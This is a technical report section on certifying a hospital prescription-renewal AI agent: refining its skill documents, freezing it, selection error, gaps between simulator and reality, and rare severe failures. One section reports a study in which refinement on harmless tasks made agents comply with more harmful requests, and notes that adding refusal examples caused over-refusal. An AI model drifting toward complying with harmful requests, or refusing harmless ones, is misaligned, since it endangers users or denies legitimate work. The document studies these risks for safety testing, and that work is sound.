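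Freezing the agent delays its learning. If a new medicine comes onto the market, the agent won't learn about it until the next version. The hospital can reduce the delay by collecting difficult live cases and using them in the next round of offline refinement. The agent then still benefits from experience, which is the useful part of the combined approach, but never changes while patients depend on it.

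### One refinement loop, step by step

*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop simple enough for a certifier to follow. A second model, the optimizer, edits a skill, which is a text document of procedures that the agent reads before each task. The agent's model and the software around it stay fixed.

1. The developer splits the tasks into a training set, a selection set and a test set.
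2. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current skill. The software records every step and gives each run a score between 0 and 1.
3. The optimizer reads the failures and the successes separately, in small groups, so that it picks up recurring mistakes and not one-off accidents. It proposes lines to add, delete or replace.
4. The optimizer merges the proposals, ranks them and keeps only the top few. By default, the number it may keep shrinks as training goes on. Small changes make it less likely that a rewrite will wipe out rules that already work.
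5. The agent attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill. The loop accepts the edit only if the score is strictly higher than the current one.
6. If the score isn't higher, the edit goes on a list of rejected edits, along with the drop it caused. The optimizer sees this list for the rest of that pass through the training tasks.
7. At the end of each pass, the agent repeats a sample of training tasks with the old and new skills. The optimizer compares the results and writes down longer-term lessons, which also have to raise the selection score.
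8. The developer runs the best skill on the test tasks and reports that score.

In the hospital's case, the optimizer might find that in several failed runs the agent had read "BD", an abbreviation for twice daily, as once daily. It would propose a line explaining the abbreviation, and the line would stay only if the agent then did better on the selection requests.

Yang and colleagues tested the loop on six benchmarks, with seven models and three ways of running them. SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations they tried. The table gives test scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its simplest setup.

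| Benchmark | No skill | Skill written by people | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions answered from search results) | 77.7% | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet work) | 41.8% | 72.9% | 80.7% |
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 33.1% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | 78.8% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| LiveMathematicianBench (mathematics) | 37.6% | 38.4% | 66.9% |
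| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 83.6% | 91.8% | 95.5% |

The average gain over using no skill is 23.5 points, far too large to be due to chance. The average lead over human-written skills is 8.6 points, and more than half of that comes from the mathematics benchmark.

Their other results show why the selection test is needed before release, since instructions that look sensible can still do harm. A skill that a model wrote in one go, without testing, cut GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA from 50.0% to 20.4%. A skill that people wrote cut the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's score on ALFWorld from 73.1% to 56.7%.

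The finished skills are also short, between about 300 and 2,000 tokens, and contain only one to four accepted edits. A pharmacist could read everything that refinement had changed in a few minutes, which would not be possible if refinement had altered the model's weights.

Even so, GPT-5.5 with its refined skills still failed between 4.5% and 33.1% of the test tasks, depending on the benchmark. Not every failed task is a harmful error, but these results don't show that such a loop can bring an agent close to the hospital's limit of 0.01% harmful errors. Yang and colleagues also moved a spreadsheet skill from one coding agent to another, where it raised the score by 59.7 points. A hospital could likewise start from another hospital's skill document, but the result would be a new configuration that needs its own test.

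### Fewer bad outcomes in a simulated wildfire

Avoiding disasters matters more to the hospital than raising average performance. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, trained a program to direct two firefighting aircraft in a detailed simulation based on the Palisades fire of January 2025. Every ten simulated minutes, for up to 16 hours, the program chose one of 24 tactics for each aircraft. It was a reinforcement learning agent, not a language model, and it learned by trying tactics and gradually favoring those that had reduced the damage.

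The outcome score runs from −1 to 1 and falls as the fire causes more casualties, cost, burnt area and emissions. It drops by a full point if the fire escapes the region. Over the last 1,000 of 3,000 simulated fires, the program averaged 0.911, compared with 0.755 for tactics chosen at random. Its scores also varied much less, and Çetinkaya and colleagues argue that in mission-critical systems "predictability is as valuable as raw performance". The medians were closer, at 0.935 and 0.888, which suggests that much of the improvement in the average came from fewer very bad fires.

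This is the most direct support for the idea that practice in a realistic simulator makes performance more predictable, but it's weak evidence for a certifier. Random tactics are easy to beat. The program always had the exact positions of the fire and the aircraft, which no real fire service has. The scores also come from training, while the program was still changing, and nobody then froze it and ran it on new fires. Even if none of those last 1,000 fires had escaped, the failure-free rule would exclude only escape rates above 0.3%.

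### Repairs that don't carry over

Most refinement starts from failures. The developer finds a renewal that the agent got wrong, changes something, and checks that the agent now gets it right. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such repairs help with other tasks. It used three methods: storing lessons in memory, editing the software around the model, and a version of SkillOpt adapted to learn from a live stream of tasks. The agents learned only from tasks they had failed, and never saw the right answers or whether they had succeeded.

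When the agents retried the tasks they had failed, they succeeded on some of them. On tasks they had never seen, they improved little, and some got worse. Extending the stream to 800 tasks didn't help. Part of the problem was that failures were misdiagnosed. For one mid-sized open model using SkillOpt on household tasks, 39.7% of the updates that the researchers reviewed were based on the wrong cause. But even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, in four of five setups the final scores on unseen tasks were no better than with no lessons. The checked lessons were correct but too closely tied to the tasks they came from.

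The hospital would be refining under much better conditions because it has an answer key and plenty of successful renewals to learn from. Zhao and colleagues found that learning from successes carried over to new tasks considerably better, whereas telling the agents their scores helped only a little. SkillOpt's results on unseen tasks were also steadier than those of the other two methods, possibly because of its selection test. The study is therefore not strong evidence against offline refinement in general, but it is strong evidence against the common practice of reporting progress by counting corrected failures. If a developer reports that the agent now handles all 40 renewals it used to get wrong, the hospital still knows very little about how the agent will handle the next 40.

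### Repeating the refinement

A developer usually refines an agent once and reports the result. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two refinement methods three times each. Both methods add lessons to an agent's memory as it works through a series of web-browsing tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the agent's scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, one of the two methods.

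ReasoningBank's average gain on the WebArena benchmark was 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant over three runs (p = 0.23). Shuffling the tasks turned the gain into a loss of 4.5 points. The benchmark's usual order starts with easy tasks, on which the agent succeeds about 75% of the time, and moves on to harder ones. With the tasks shuffled, the agent apparently drew worse lessons. Some of its notes recommended programming interfaces when it could only use a browser. Giving the memory-writing model more information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the lost performance.

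These agents were learning online, so the finding mainly supports freezing. The hospital can't control whether patients send in easy renewals first, but a developer working offline can choose the order, repeat the process several times and keep the best result.

But repeating the same offline refinement can produce very different agents. In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five refinement methods three times each on ALFWorld and tested the resulting agents on 134 tasks. Their method, ADIAS, rewrites the agent's code while keeping a list of recurring faults, the repairs it has tried for each, and whether they worked. AHE edits a fixed set of components, and the other two methods in the table rewrite code without such a list.

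| Method | Average score ± standard deviation over three refinements | Tasks that all three agents solved | Tasks that at least one agent solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 54.7% ± 19.2 | 23.1% | 89.6% |
| DGM-H | 71.6% ± 3.3 | 46.3% | 93.3% |
| AHE | 81.1% ± 2.4 | 68.7% | 88.8% |
| ADIAS | 93.3% ± 1.3 | 86.6% | 98.5% |

Three refinements are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but the difference between 19.2 points for Meta-Harness and 1.3 for ADIAS is hard to dismiss. A good record for Meta-Harness at one hospital would be weak evidence that the agent it produced at the next would perform well. ADIAS was much more consistent, although its three agents still disagreed on about 12% of the tasks.

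The fifth method, SkillOpt, scored 0% all three times, although Yang and colleagues reported 95.5% for it on the same benchmark. The setups were different. Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave each method only ten rounds, and had the same model act as both agent and optimizer. They attribute the zero to SkillOpt's inability to add parts such as a memory to the agent. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the small GPT-5.4-nano scored 34.3% with no skill in Yang and colleagues' setup. Whatever the reason, a refinement method's published results are poor evidence of how it will perform with another model and other software.

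Freezing an agent doesn't make its scores repeatable either. Jiang and colleagues ran the same finished agents twice on 32 customer service tasks. AHE's agent solved 18 the first time and 12 the second. The ADIAS agent solved 26 each time, but only 23 of those were the same tasks.

A refinement loop can also label a fault as fixed too early. ADIAS, for example, lists a fault as "confirmed fixed" once it has been absent from two consecutive evaluations. If each evaluation has 15 runs, the fault could still occur in as many as 9.5% of runs. The rule is sensible for deciding what to work on next, but a hospital should not use the label as evidence in its safety file.

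### Learning to act and forgetting to refuse

Refinement can also make an agent less safe while its scores improve. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a form of offline refinement in which an agent collects procedures from harmless tasks and its memory is then frozen. All seven models carried out a larger share of harmful requests after this refinement, on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which covers harmful requests to web-browsing agents, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

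This is probably because lessons from harmless tasks teach the agent how to get things done but not when to stop. In related tests of agents that kept learning, the researchers replaced the lessons with general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's figure on BrowserART was 38% with the general instructions and 51% with the lessons, so the worse result came from the lessons' content rather than the longer prompt. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused some harmless requests.

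The hospital isn't mainly worried about malicious requests, and newer models may resist this effect better, but the same thing could plausibly happen with doubtful renewals. Most renewals are routine, so an agent that practices on a random sample will mostly learn to issue them. It could get faster and more accurate on ordinary requests while referring fewer dangerous ones to a pharmacist. The practice set should therefore include many requests that the agent ought to refer. The separate limits on harmful errors and needless referrals would help catch an agent that had become too ready to issue renewals or too ready to refer them.

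This study also shows that testing before release protects patients only from the kinds of harm the tests measure. If the developer had measured only task success, this agent would have passed, and freezing it would have preserved the fault.

### The winner's score is too high

Keeping the best-scoring version also selects for luck. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate agents that all succeed on exactly 90% of tasks, and scores each one on 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200, or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 4 points, above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 94%, which suggests a 6% failure rate, although its true failure rate is 10%, the same as the other 19.

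The table gives the winner's average score for other numbers of candidates, all with a true success rate of 90%.

| Candidates | Scored on 200 tasks | Scored on 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 91.6% |

Adding tasks reduces the error quickly, and adding candidates increases it slowly. The table assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Versions from one refinement loop tend to fail the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and differ less by luck. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner of 20 candidates would score about 93% on average on 200 tasks.

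Selection error also makes confidence bounds unreliable. If the developer computed a 95% bound from the winner's 200 results as though the winner had been the only candidate, the bound would be wrong about 48% of the time in this example, instead of at most 5%.

A loop like SkillOpt's can accumulate useless edits in the same way. If the 20 candidates are a starting version and 19 successive edits that don't affect performance, about two of the edits will still set a new high score and be accepted. These edits do little harm by themselves, but they will make the developer's chart show steady progress that isn't real.

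Small selection sets make this much worse. Jiang and colleagues chose each winner from 11 versions, using only 15 to 25 tasks. If all 11 versions were 90% reliable, there would be a 92% chance that at least one got a perfect score on 15 tasks. Jiang and colleagues avoided reporting inflated results by running the winner on separate test tasks, as Yang and colleagues did.

A bigger problem for the hospital is that harmful errors barely affect the selection score. If the developer compares versions on 1,000 requests, an agent exactly at the hospital's limit has a 90% chance of making no harmful errors, but an agent ten times worse still has a 37% chance. An edit that halved needless referrals and made harmful errors ten times more common would usually raise the overall score, so the loop would accept it.

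The developer can reduce this risk by filling the selection set with difficult cases, such as patients on many medicines, and rejecting any edit that adds a harmful error. Unlike the final test, the selection set doesn't have to match the hospital's usual mix of requests, because nobody needs to estimate a failure rate from it.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Refinement can lower the agent's real failure rate and so improve its chances of passing the final test. An agent that makes a harmful error on 1 request in 1,000 has practically no chance of completing 29,956 clean runs, but if refinement lowers that rate to 1 in 100,000, the agent will usually pass. The scores from refinement don't count toward the guarantee, so an agent that passed the same test without refinement would deserve the same certificate.

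Freezing the agent lets the hospital apply the test result to the version that handles its renewals, but it keeps the agent's faults along with its skills. The agent must actually stay unchanged, so if an outside company runs the model, the contract should specify the exact version and forbid silent updates.

Only the sealed test can establish the bound of at most 1 harmful error in 10,000, because it is free of selection error. Realistic practice may well narrow the range of outcomes, as it seems to have done in the firefighting simulator, but the hospital can't know by how much until it runs the frozen agent on requests that weren't used to refine it.

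Even a sealed test can't anticipate how people will respond to the new agent. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) argues that an update should be judged by whether it's still an improvement under the conditions it creates. If the refined agent answers within a minute, clinics may start sending it the complicated renewals that they used to discuss with a pharmacist by phone. The improvement would then have made the mix of requests harder than the one in last year's log.

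## Checking the simulator against the real setting

The final test of the hospital's agent, like the practice runs during refinement, is partly a simulation. The 29,956 sealed requests are real, but the agent works on them in a copy of the records system, no pharmacy fills the prescriptions, and no clinic phones back. A clean result shows only that the agent rarely fails in the copy, so before relying on that result, the hospital needs evidence that a run that passes in the copy would also pass in the hospital.

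For certification, a simulator should be called "high-fidelity" for a stated property if runs that pass on that property in the simulator also pass on it in the real setting. People often use the term to mean that a simulator is detailed, but detail doesn't guarantee this match. A simulator could reproduce every screen of the records system but deliver every prescription instantly, while the real link to the pharmacy sometimes drops one. The hospital could then wrongly conclude that its prescriptions will arrive. A much cruder simulator could be faithful for the property "no dose exceeds the listed maximum", which depends only on the prescription and a table.

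### Where the two settings can differ

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from robotics a classification of the ways a simulator can differ from reality: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions do, and how the result is scored. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Mismatch | In the simulator | In the hospital |
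|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typed requests in full sentences | Scans, abbreviations, typing errors, other languages |
| Actions | One tool for each job | Two tools with similar names, one of them out of date |
| Effects | Every command works at once | Timeouts, delays, half-completed orders |
| Scoring | The prescription matches the answer key | The patient gets the right medicine in time |

The main example is a mismatch in observations. Test requests are usually in English, and so are the values that software tools require. When a user writes in Chinese, a model may interpret the request correctly and choose the right tool, but fill in a value in Chinese that the tool can't use. In the cited results, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and the error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5 ranked fourth of five models in English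 and first in Chinese, so a buyer with Chinese-speaking users who relied on an English-only simulator would have chosen the wrong model.

Developers can vary the simulator by adding typing errors, confusingly similar tools and random timeouts. Roboticists call this domain randomization. It should make the agent more robust, but it doesn't measure how often the hospital's pharmacy link times out.

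Liu and colleagues measure the gap as the agent's average score in simulation minus its average score in reality. A certifier also needs to know whether the individual verdicts match, because they can differ even when the averages are equal. If an agent passes 99% of requests in both settings but fails on different ones, the gap is zero, yet the agent fails in the hospital on about 1% of the requests it passed in the simulator.

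### The smart home that passed 240 times

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, compared verdicts one pair at a time. They ran the same commands in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home with smart lights, and defined two measures for any stated property:

> verdict fidelity = probability that the simulator and the real setting give the same verdict
>
> false clearance risk = probability that a run fails in the real setting, given that it passed in the simulator

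False clearance risk matters more to a certifier than verdict fidelity, because a simulator that wrongly fails good runs mostly wastes time. In the example above, verdict fidelity is 98% and false clearance risk is about 1%.

The real verdicts came from the home's software and from a camera pointed at the lights. The camera qualified only if its brightness readings with the light on and off differed by a fixed minimum and by at least 20 times their normal fluctuation. If it didn't qualify, or if data were missing, the researchers recorded no verdict instead of counting the pair as agreement. Two early sessions failed such checks, one at dusk and one at midday.

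In the main single-light trials, the simulator passed all 240 runs on four properties. The real home gave four different answers.

| Property | Simulated passes that failed in the real home |
|---|---|
| The command was reported complete when checked | 240 of 240 |
| The home's software reported the right state | 20 of 240 |
| The camera showed the light in the right state | 42 of 240 |
| The light was in the right state once everything had settled | 0 of 240 |

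All 42 failures on camera came from commands to switch a light off. Each time, the light was still on when checked no more than a quarter of a second later. Checking the settled state instead would have missed all 42 failures. Timing can greatly affect measured success even inside a simulator. In SimuHome's published results, waiting three seconds before checking raised one agent's success on light-changing tasks from 44% to 62%.

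A light that goes out a fraction of a second late is harmless, but a similar delay could matter in the hospital. If the agent cancels an old dose and issues a new one, the pharmacy's system may briefly list both, and a dispensing machine that reads the list at that moment could fill both. The hospital should therefore state when each property has to be true. The zero in the last row also doesn't mean there is no risk of false clearance, because 240 clean pairs rule out only a risk above 1.2%.

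Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict false clearances in a part of the home that they had not yet measured physically, where a door sensor switches a lamp. Here the pass came from the home's real software with virtual devices attached, not from SimuHome. They based their forecasts on failure rates from earlier trials, sorted by property and by whether the light was going on or off. Over 132 new trials in eleven sessions, these forecasts beat ones that ignored those distinctions every time. A table of each device's past delays did better still in seven of the last eight sessions. Six of those eight sessions produced identical results, so the evidence is weaker than 132 trials would normally provide.

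### A second simulator with the same blind spots

One safeguard is to require a pass from two simulators built by different people. Zhan and colleagues tried this by adding a second simulator, S5-HES, and testing it on 160 cases whose real outcomes they had already recorded. S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate the 40 cases that required a check after a twentieth of a second. On the other 120, the two simulators gave the same result every time, and both passed the same 21 runs that had failed on camera.

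Requiring both simulators to pass lowered the false clearance risk for what the camera showed from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120). The whole improvement came from giving no verdict on a quarter of the cases. Two simulators probably agree because their designers simplify the same things, which is also why separately written programs fail together. In this case, neither simulator modeled the time a lamp takes to go dark.

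### How far the smart-home results carry over

The false clearance rates come from one home and a few devices, mostly lights, and Zhan and colleagues say that their profile "estimates risk, not certification". They repeated the basic audit in an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials) and found no false clearances for reported or settled states. At both sites, the software updated a light's status only after the device confirmed the change, so there was no interval in which the status could be wrong. The cameras there were too slow to record what happened in the first fraction of a second, so those checks were inconclusive.

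The risk of a false clearance is therefore specific to each installation, so the hospital can't use another hospital's figure, but it can ask the same question about confirmation. If the records system marks a prescription "sent" when the agent submits it, a simulator that checks this mark will pass runs in which the pharmacy received nothing. If the system waits for the pharmacy's acknowledgment before marking the prescription, checking the mark won't produce this kind of false clearance.

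Pairing runs is also harder when an agent chooses its own actions. Two of the agent setups did what the scenario called for in only 52% to 88% of simulated runs, and the researchers had nothing to compare in the remaining runs. The hospital's agent may likewise open different records in the two settings, so each pair of runs has to start from the same request and be compared on final results.

### Simulated patients and staff

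People are probably the hardest part of the hospital to simulate. In many agent tests, a second language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that model with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

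Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent makes a mistake, which the researchers call "easy mode". When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best of 31 simulated customers scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Telling one model how people behave made some of its habits more lifelike but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

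Real people can make an agent's job easier on some tasks and harder on others, even when its average success rate is close to the simulated one. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks an agent never solved in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it always solved. The agent's average with simulated customers was 50% by design, and its average with people in the United States was 45.2%. With people, it solved the tasks it had never solved in simulation 30.8% of the time, and the tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation only 39.0% of the time. Some of this is regression to the mean, since five attempts measure a task's difficulty only roughly.

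The simulator also matched real users less closely in some groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points per difficulty level for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people over 55, the agent's success rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second. A hospital has many older patients, and they renew most often, so a simulator that is inaccurate for them would give the hospital the wrong failure rate for its most frequent users.

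Matching the overall success rate is therefore a weak check on a simulated patient. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should also reproduce which kinds of conversation fail and how. Even detailed checks can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, stopping too early or favoring one agent. Of four existing sets of checks, two detected six faults, one detected five, and the one adapted from the study of 451 people detected none. All four missed the favoritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. Some combined scores rose when the simulated user had instructions to accept broken work. The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also chosen which faults to plant.

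The hospital can avoid much of this problem by using the original wording of requests from its log. It needs a simulated person only when the agent asks a question that nobody asked at the time, such as whether the patient still takes a medicine. The hospital should report results from those runs separately, and staff could play the patient in a sample of them to see whether the results change.

### Averages that nearly match

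Robotics has more experience with paired tests. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a real home in simulation and tested three systems on matched household tasks in both, with 30 attempts per task in each. One system was Codex, a coding agent that ran on GPT-6 Astra and wrote programs to control the robot. The other two were models that controlled the robot directly. Scores are out of 100 and include credit for partial progress.

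| System | Specified tasks: simulated → real | Open-ended scenarios: simulated → real |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 → 31.9 | 8.7 → 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 → 13.5 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 → 8.2 | 2.4 → 0.0 |

Mao and colleagues call the rankings broadly consistent. Codex led in every column, but the other two systems swapped places in the open-ended scenarios. Codex's score for recovering from failures rose slightly rather than falling, from 24.1 in simulation to 25.0 in reality. A simulator this close to reality is useful for choosing between systems whose performance is far apart, but average progress scores don't show which simulated successes would have failed in the real home.

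*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, reports that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also pass on the real robot. In one of the few cases the survey found, programs solved 10 tasks in simulation and 8 of them on the real robot. In another, programs passed 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones.

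Even without pairs, two pass rates put a floor under the false clearance risk. The share of runs that pass in both settings can't exceed the real pass rate, so:

> false clearance risk ≥ 1 − (real pass rate ÷ simulated pass rate)

If an agent passes 72 runs in simulation and 62 in reality, at least 14% of the runs that passed in simulation would fail in reality. For the agent that succeeded with 77.8% of simulated customers and 63.6% of people, the minimum is 18%. The true risk could be higher, since some runs may fail in simulation and pass in reality. Both minimums are far above what the hospital could accept.

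### What false clearances do to the hospital's claim

Failures in the hospital are of two kinds: those that the simulator would also have shown, and those that it would have passed. Counting only the second kind gives:

> real failure rate ≥ simulator pass rate × false clearance risk

Suppose the agent passes 99.99% of simulated renewals and the false clearance risk for harmful errors is 1%. The real rate of harmful errors is then at least about 1 in 100, or ten a day, no matter how many more simulated runs are added. That is a hundred times the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000.

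The hospital therefore has to show that the false clearance risk is itself below 1 in 10,000, and it can show that directly only with paired trials in the real setting. The failure-free rule also applies to requests that passed in the simulator.

| Paired real trials, all passing | False clearance risk ruled out | Harmful errors a day that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 9.5% | 95 |
| 240 | Above 1.2% | 12 |
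| 2,995 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 29,956 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |

In the last row, the 29,956 clean runs in the real setting are enough to prove the claim without the simulator.

Combining the two kinds of evidence requires even more testing. The real failure rate is at most the simulator's failure rate plus the false clearance risk, so the hospital could allow 1 in 20,000 for each. It would then need 59,914 clean simulated runs and 59,914 clean paired trials. If the real failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, at least one of the two would be above 1 in 20,000, and the agent would pass that part of the test less than 5% of the time.

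### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Roboticists have an answer to this arithmetic. A simulator doesn't have to be right if its error is known, and a few real trials can measure the error. SureSim, the method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, runs some tasks in both settings and many more in simulation only:

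> estimate = average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs + average simulated result over all runs

The first term corrects the simulator's bias, and the second uses the large number of simulated runs. The method gives a valid confidence interval for any number of trials. In tests of a robot arm that picked up toys and other objects, 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same improvement. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With another robot policy and a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was a little over 20%.

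The saving disappeared when Badithela and colleagues left out one difficult starting position. The simulator's results separated the difficult position from the easy ones, but among the easy ones they had a correlation of about −0.05 with the real results. Combining real and simulated results helps only if the difference between them varies less than the real results do, however many simulations are run.

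When results are pass or fail and failures are rare, this condition holds only if more than half of the requests that fail in the simulator also fail in the hospital. Let p be the real failure rate, q the simulated failure rate, and b the share of requests that fail in both. The variance of the real results is about p, and the variance of the difference is about p + q − 2b, which is smaller than p only if b is more than half of q.

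The hospital could use SureSim to estimate the rate of needless referrals. Suppose 8% of requests end in one in each setting, and 80% of the simulated ones also occur in the real setting. The variance is then 0.074 for the real results and 0.032 for the difference between real and simulated results, so with unlimited simulation about 435 paired trials would be as precise as 1,000 real trials alone. If only half of the simulated referrals also occurred in the real setting, the variance of the difference would be 0.08, and the combined estimate would be less precise than one from the real trials alone. A variant of the method gives the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly, but it still needs some correlation between simulated and real results to help. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for bell-shaped data that this correlation must exceed about 0.58 with 10 real trials and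 0.19 with 60.

SureSim does not improve the estimate of the harmful error rate when the agent makes no harmful errors in the simulator, because every simulated result is then the same and the estimate reduces to the average of the real trials. Even a perfect simulator would not help enough, because after n paired trials without a disagreement, the simulator and the real setting could still disagree on about 3 ÷ n of requests.

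*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need matched pairs. It tests each possible failure rate by placing imaginary bets against it, starting with a stake of 1. If that rate is the true one, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which the stake does reach 20. Simulator results only guide the choice of bets, and real trials determine the winnings, so the result is valid however bad the simulators are. In experiments, the range of rates not ruled out was on average 52% narrower than with other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

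The failure-free rule also applies to this method. The best permitted bet against a failure rate p multiplies the stake by 1 ÷ (1 − p) after each clean run. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the stake reaches 20 after 29,956 clean runs, the same number the hospital would need without a simulator.

### Making the test real one part at a time

The hospital can also reduce the problem by simulating less. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of ground tests in which more of the spacecraft is real at each stage. The right-hand column of the table adapts these stages to the hospital.

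| Spacecraft stage | What is new | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Textbook physics | Invented patients and a mock database |
| Detailed simulation | Models checked against spacecraft data | Logged requests on a copy of the records |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | The servers and network the agent will use |
| Hardware in the loop | Real control board, sensors and actuators | The real records software and pharmacy link, with dummy patients |
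| Robotic emulation | Physical motion and sensor noise | Staff playing patients and clinics |
| Orbit | The mission itself | Live renewals |

At each stage of testing on the ground, the surroundings must respond to what the system does. Hobbs and colleagues note that traditional tests often feed in prerecorded data, which can't show how one decision affects the next. Li and colleagues describe a case in robotic endoscopy where a controller appeared to work on replayed data, but all 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop. The hospital's logged requests have the same weakness whenever the agent acts differently from the pharmacist.

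Hobbs and colleagues applied most of these stages to a small neural network that steered a satellite about the size of a shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor on target without pointing it within 45 degrees of the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with the control hardware, and skipped robotic emulation because the network did no sensing. The processor tests revealed an error in calculating the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between maneuvers. Finding either fault in orbit would have used up scarce flight time.

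The behavior in orbit closely matched the ground tests, but the researchers made that comparison after the flight, when they could use the satellite's actual starting position in the simulations. They write that before a flight, ground tests are useful mainly for "trends and expected performance bounds". There were also far too few tests to estimate a failure rate. Eight hardware tests without a failure would rule out only rates above 31%.

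For the hospital, the stages are an easy way to find faults in the parts that every renewal passes through. If the real pharmacy link rejects all prescriptions for liquid medicines, a single dummy prescription for one will reveal the fault. No number of runs on a copy without that link would reveal it. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 renewals will almost certainly go undetected in all the ground stages.

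## Dealing with rare and severe failures

An agent passes the hospital's final test by making no harmful errors in 29,956 runs, so a pass gives the hospital no examples of the errors the agent will eventually make. The worst errors are even rarer. Suppose an agent's rate of harmful errors is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, and one in ten of those errors is a tenfold overdose. A full month of random requests would have only a 26% chance of including such an overdose. Testers can deliberately search for these failures, and engineers can make some of them impossible.

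### Sampling more of the hard cases

Suppose 1% of renewals are hard cases, such as handwritten requests for patients on ten or more medicines, and the agent makes a harmful error on 0.8% of these and 0.002% of the rest. Its overall rate of harmful errors is then just under 1 in 10,000, and hard cases account for 80% of them. In 10,000 random trials, the hospital should expect about one harmful error, and it would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

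If the tester draws half of the 10,000 requests from the hard cases, about 40 will fail. The raw failure rate is now far too high, so the tester has to weight each failure, as for any test whose mix of requests differs from real use:

> estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum, over all failures, of (share in use ÷ share in the test)

A failure on a hard case counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02 of a failure, and a failure on any other request counts as 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or 1.98 failures. Forty failures on hard cases therefore count as 0.8 failures in 10,000, which is their correct contribution.

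| | 10,000 random requests | 5,000 hard and 5,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures on hard cases | 0.8 | 40 |
| Expected failures on other requests | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.64 in 10,000 |

In the last row, observing forty times as many failures reduces the standard error by only about a third, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary requests. A single failure among those would more than triple the estimate. Even the best possible split, with about 17% hard cases, gives a standard error of 0.53 in 10,000.

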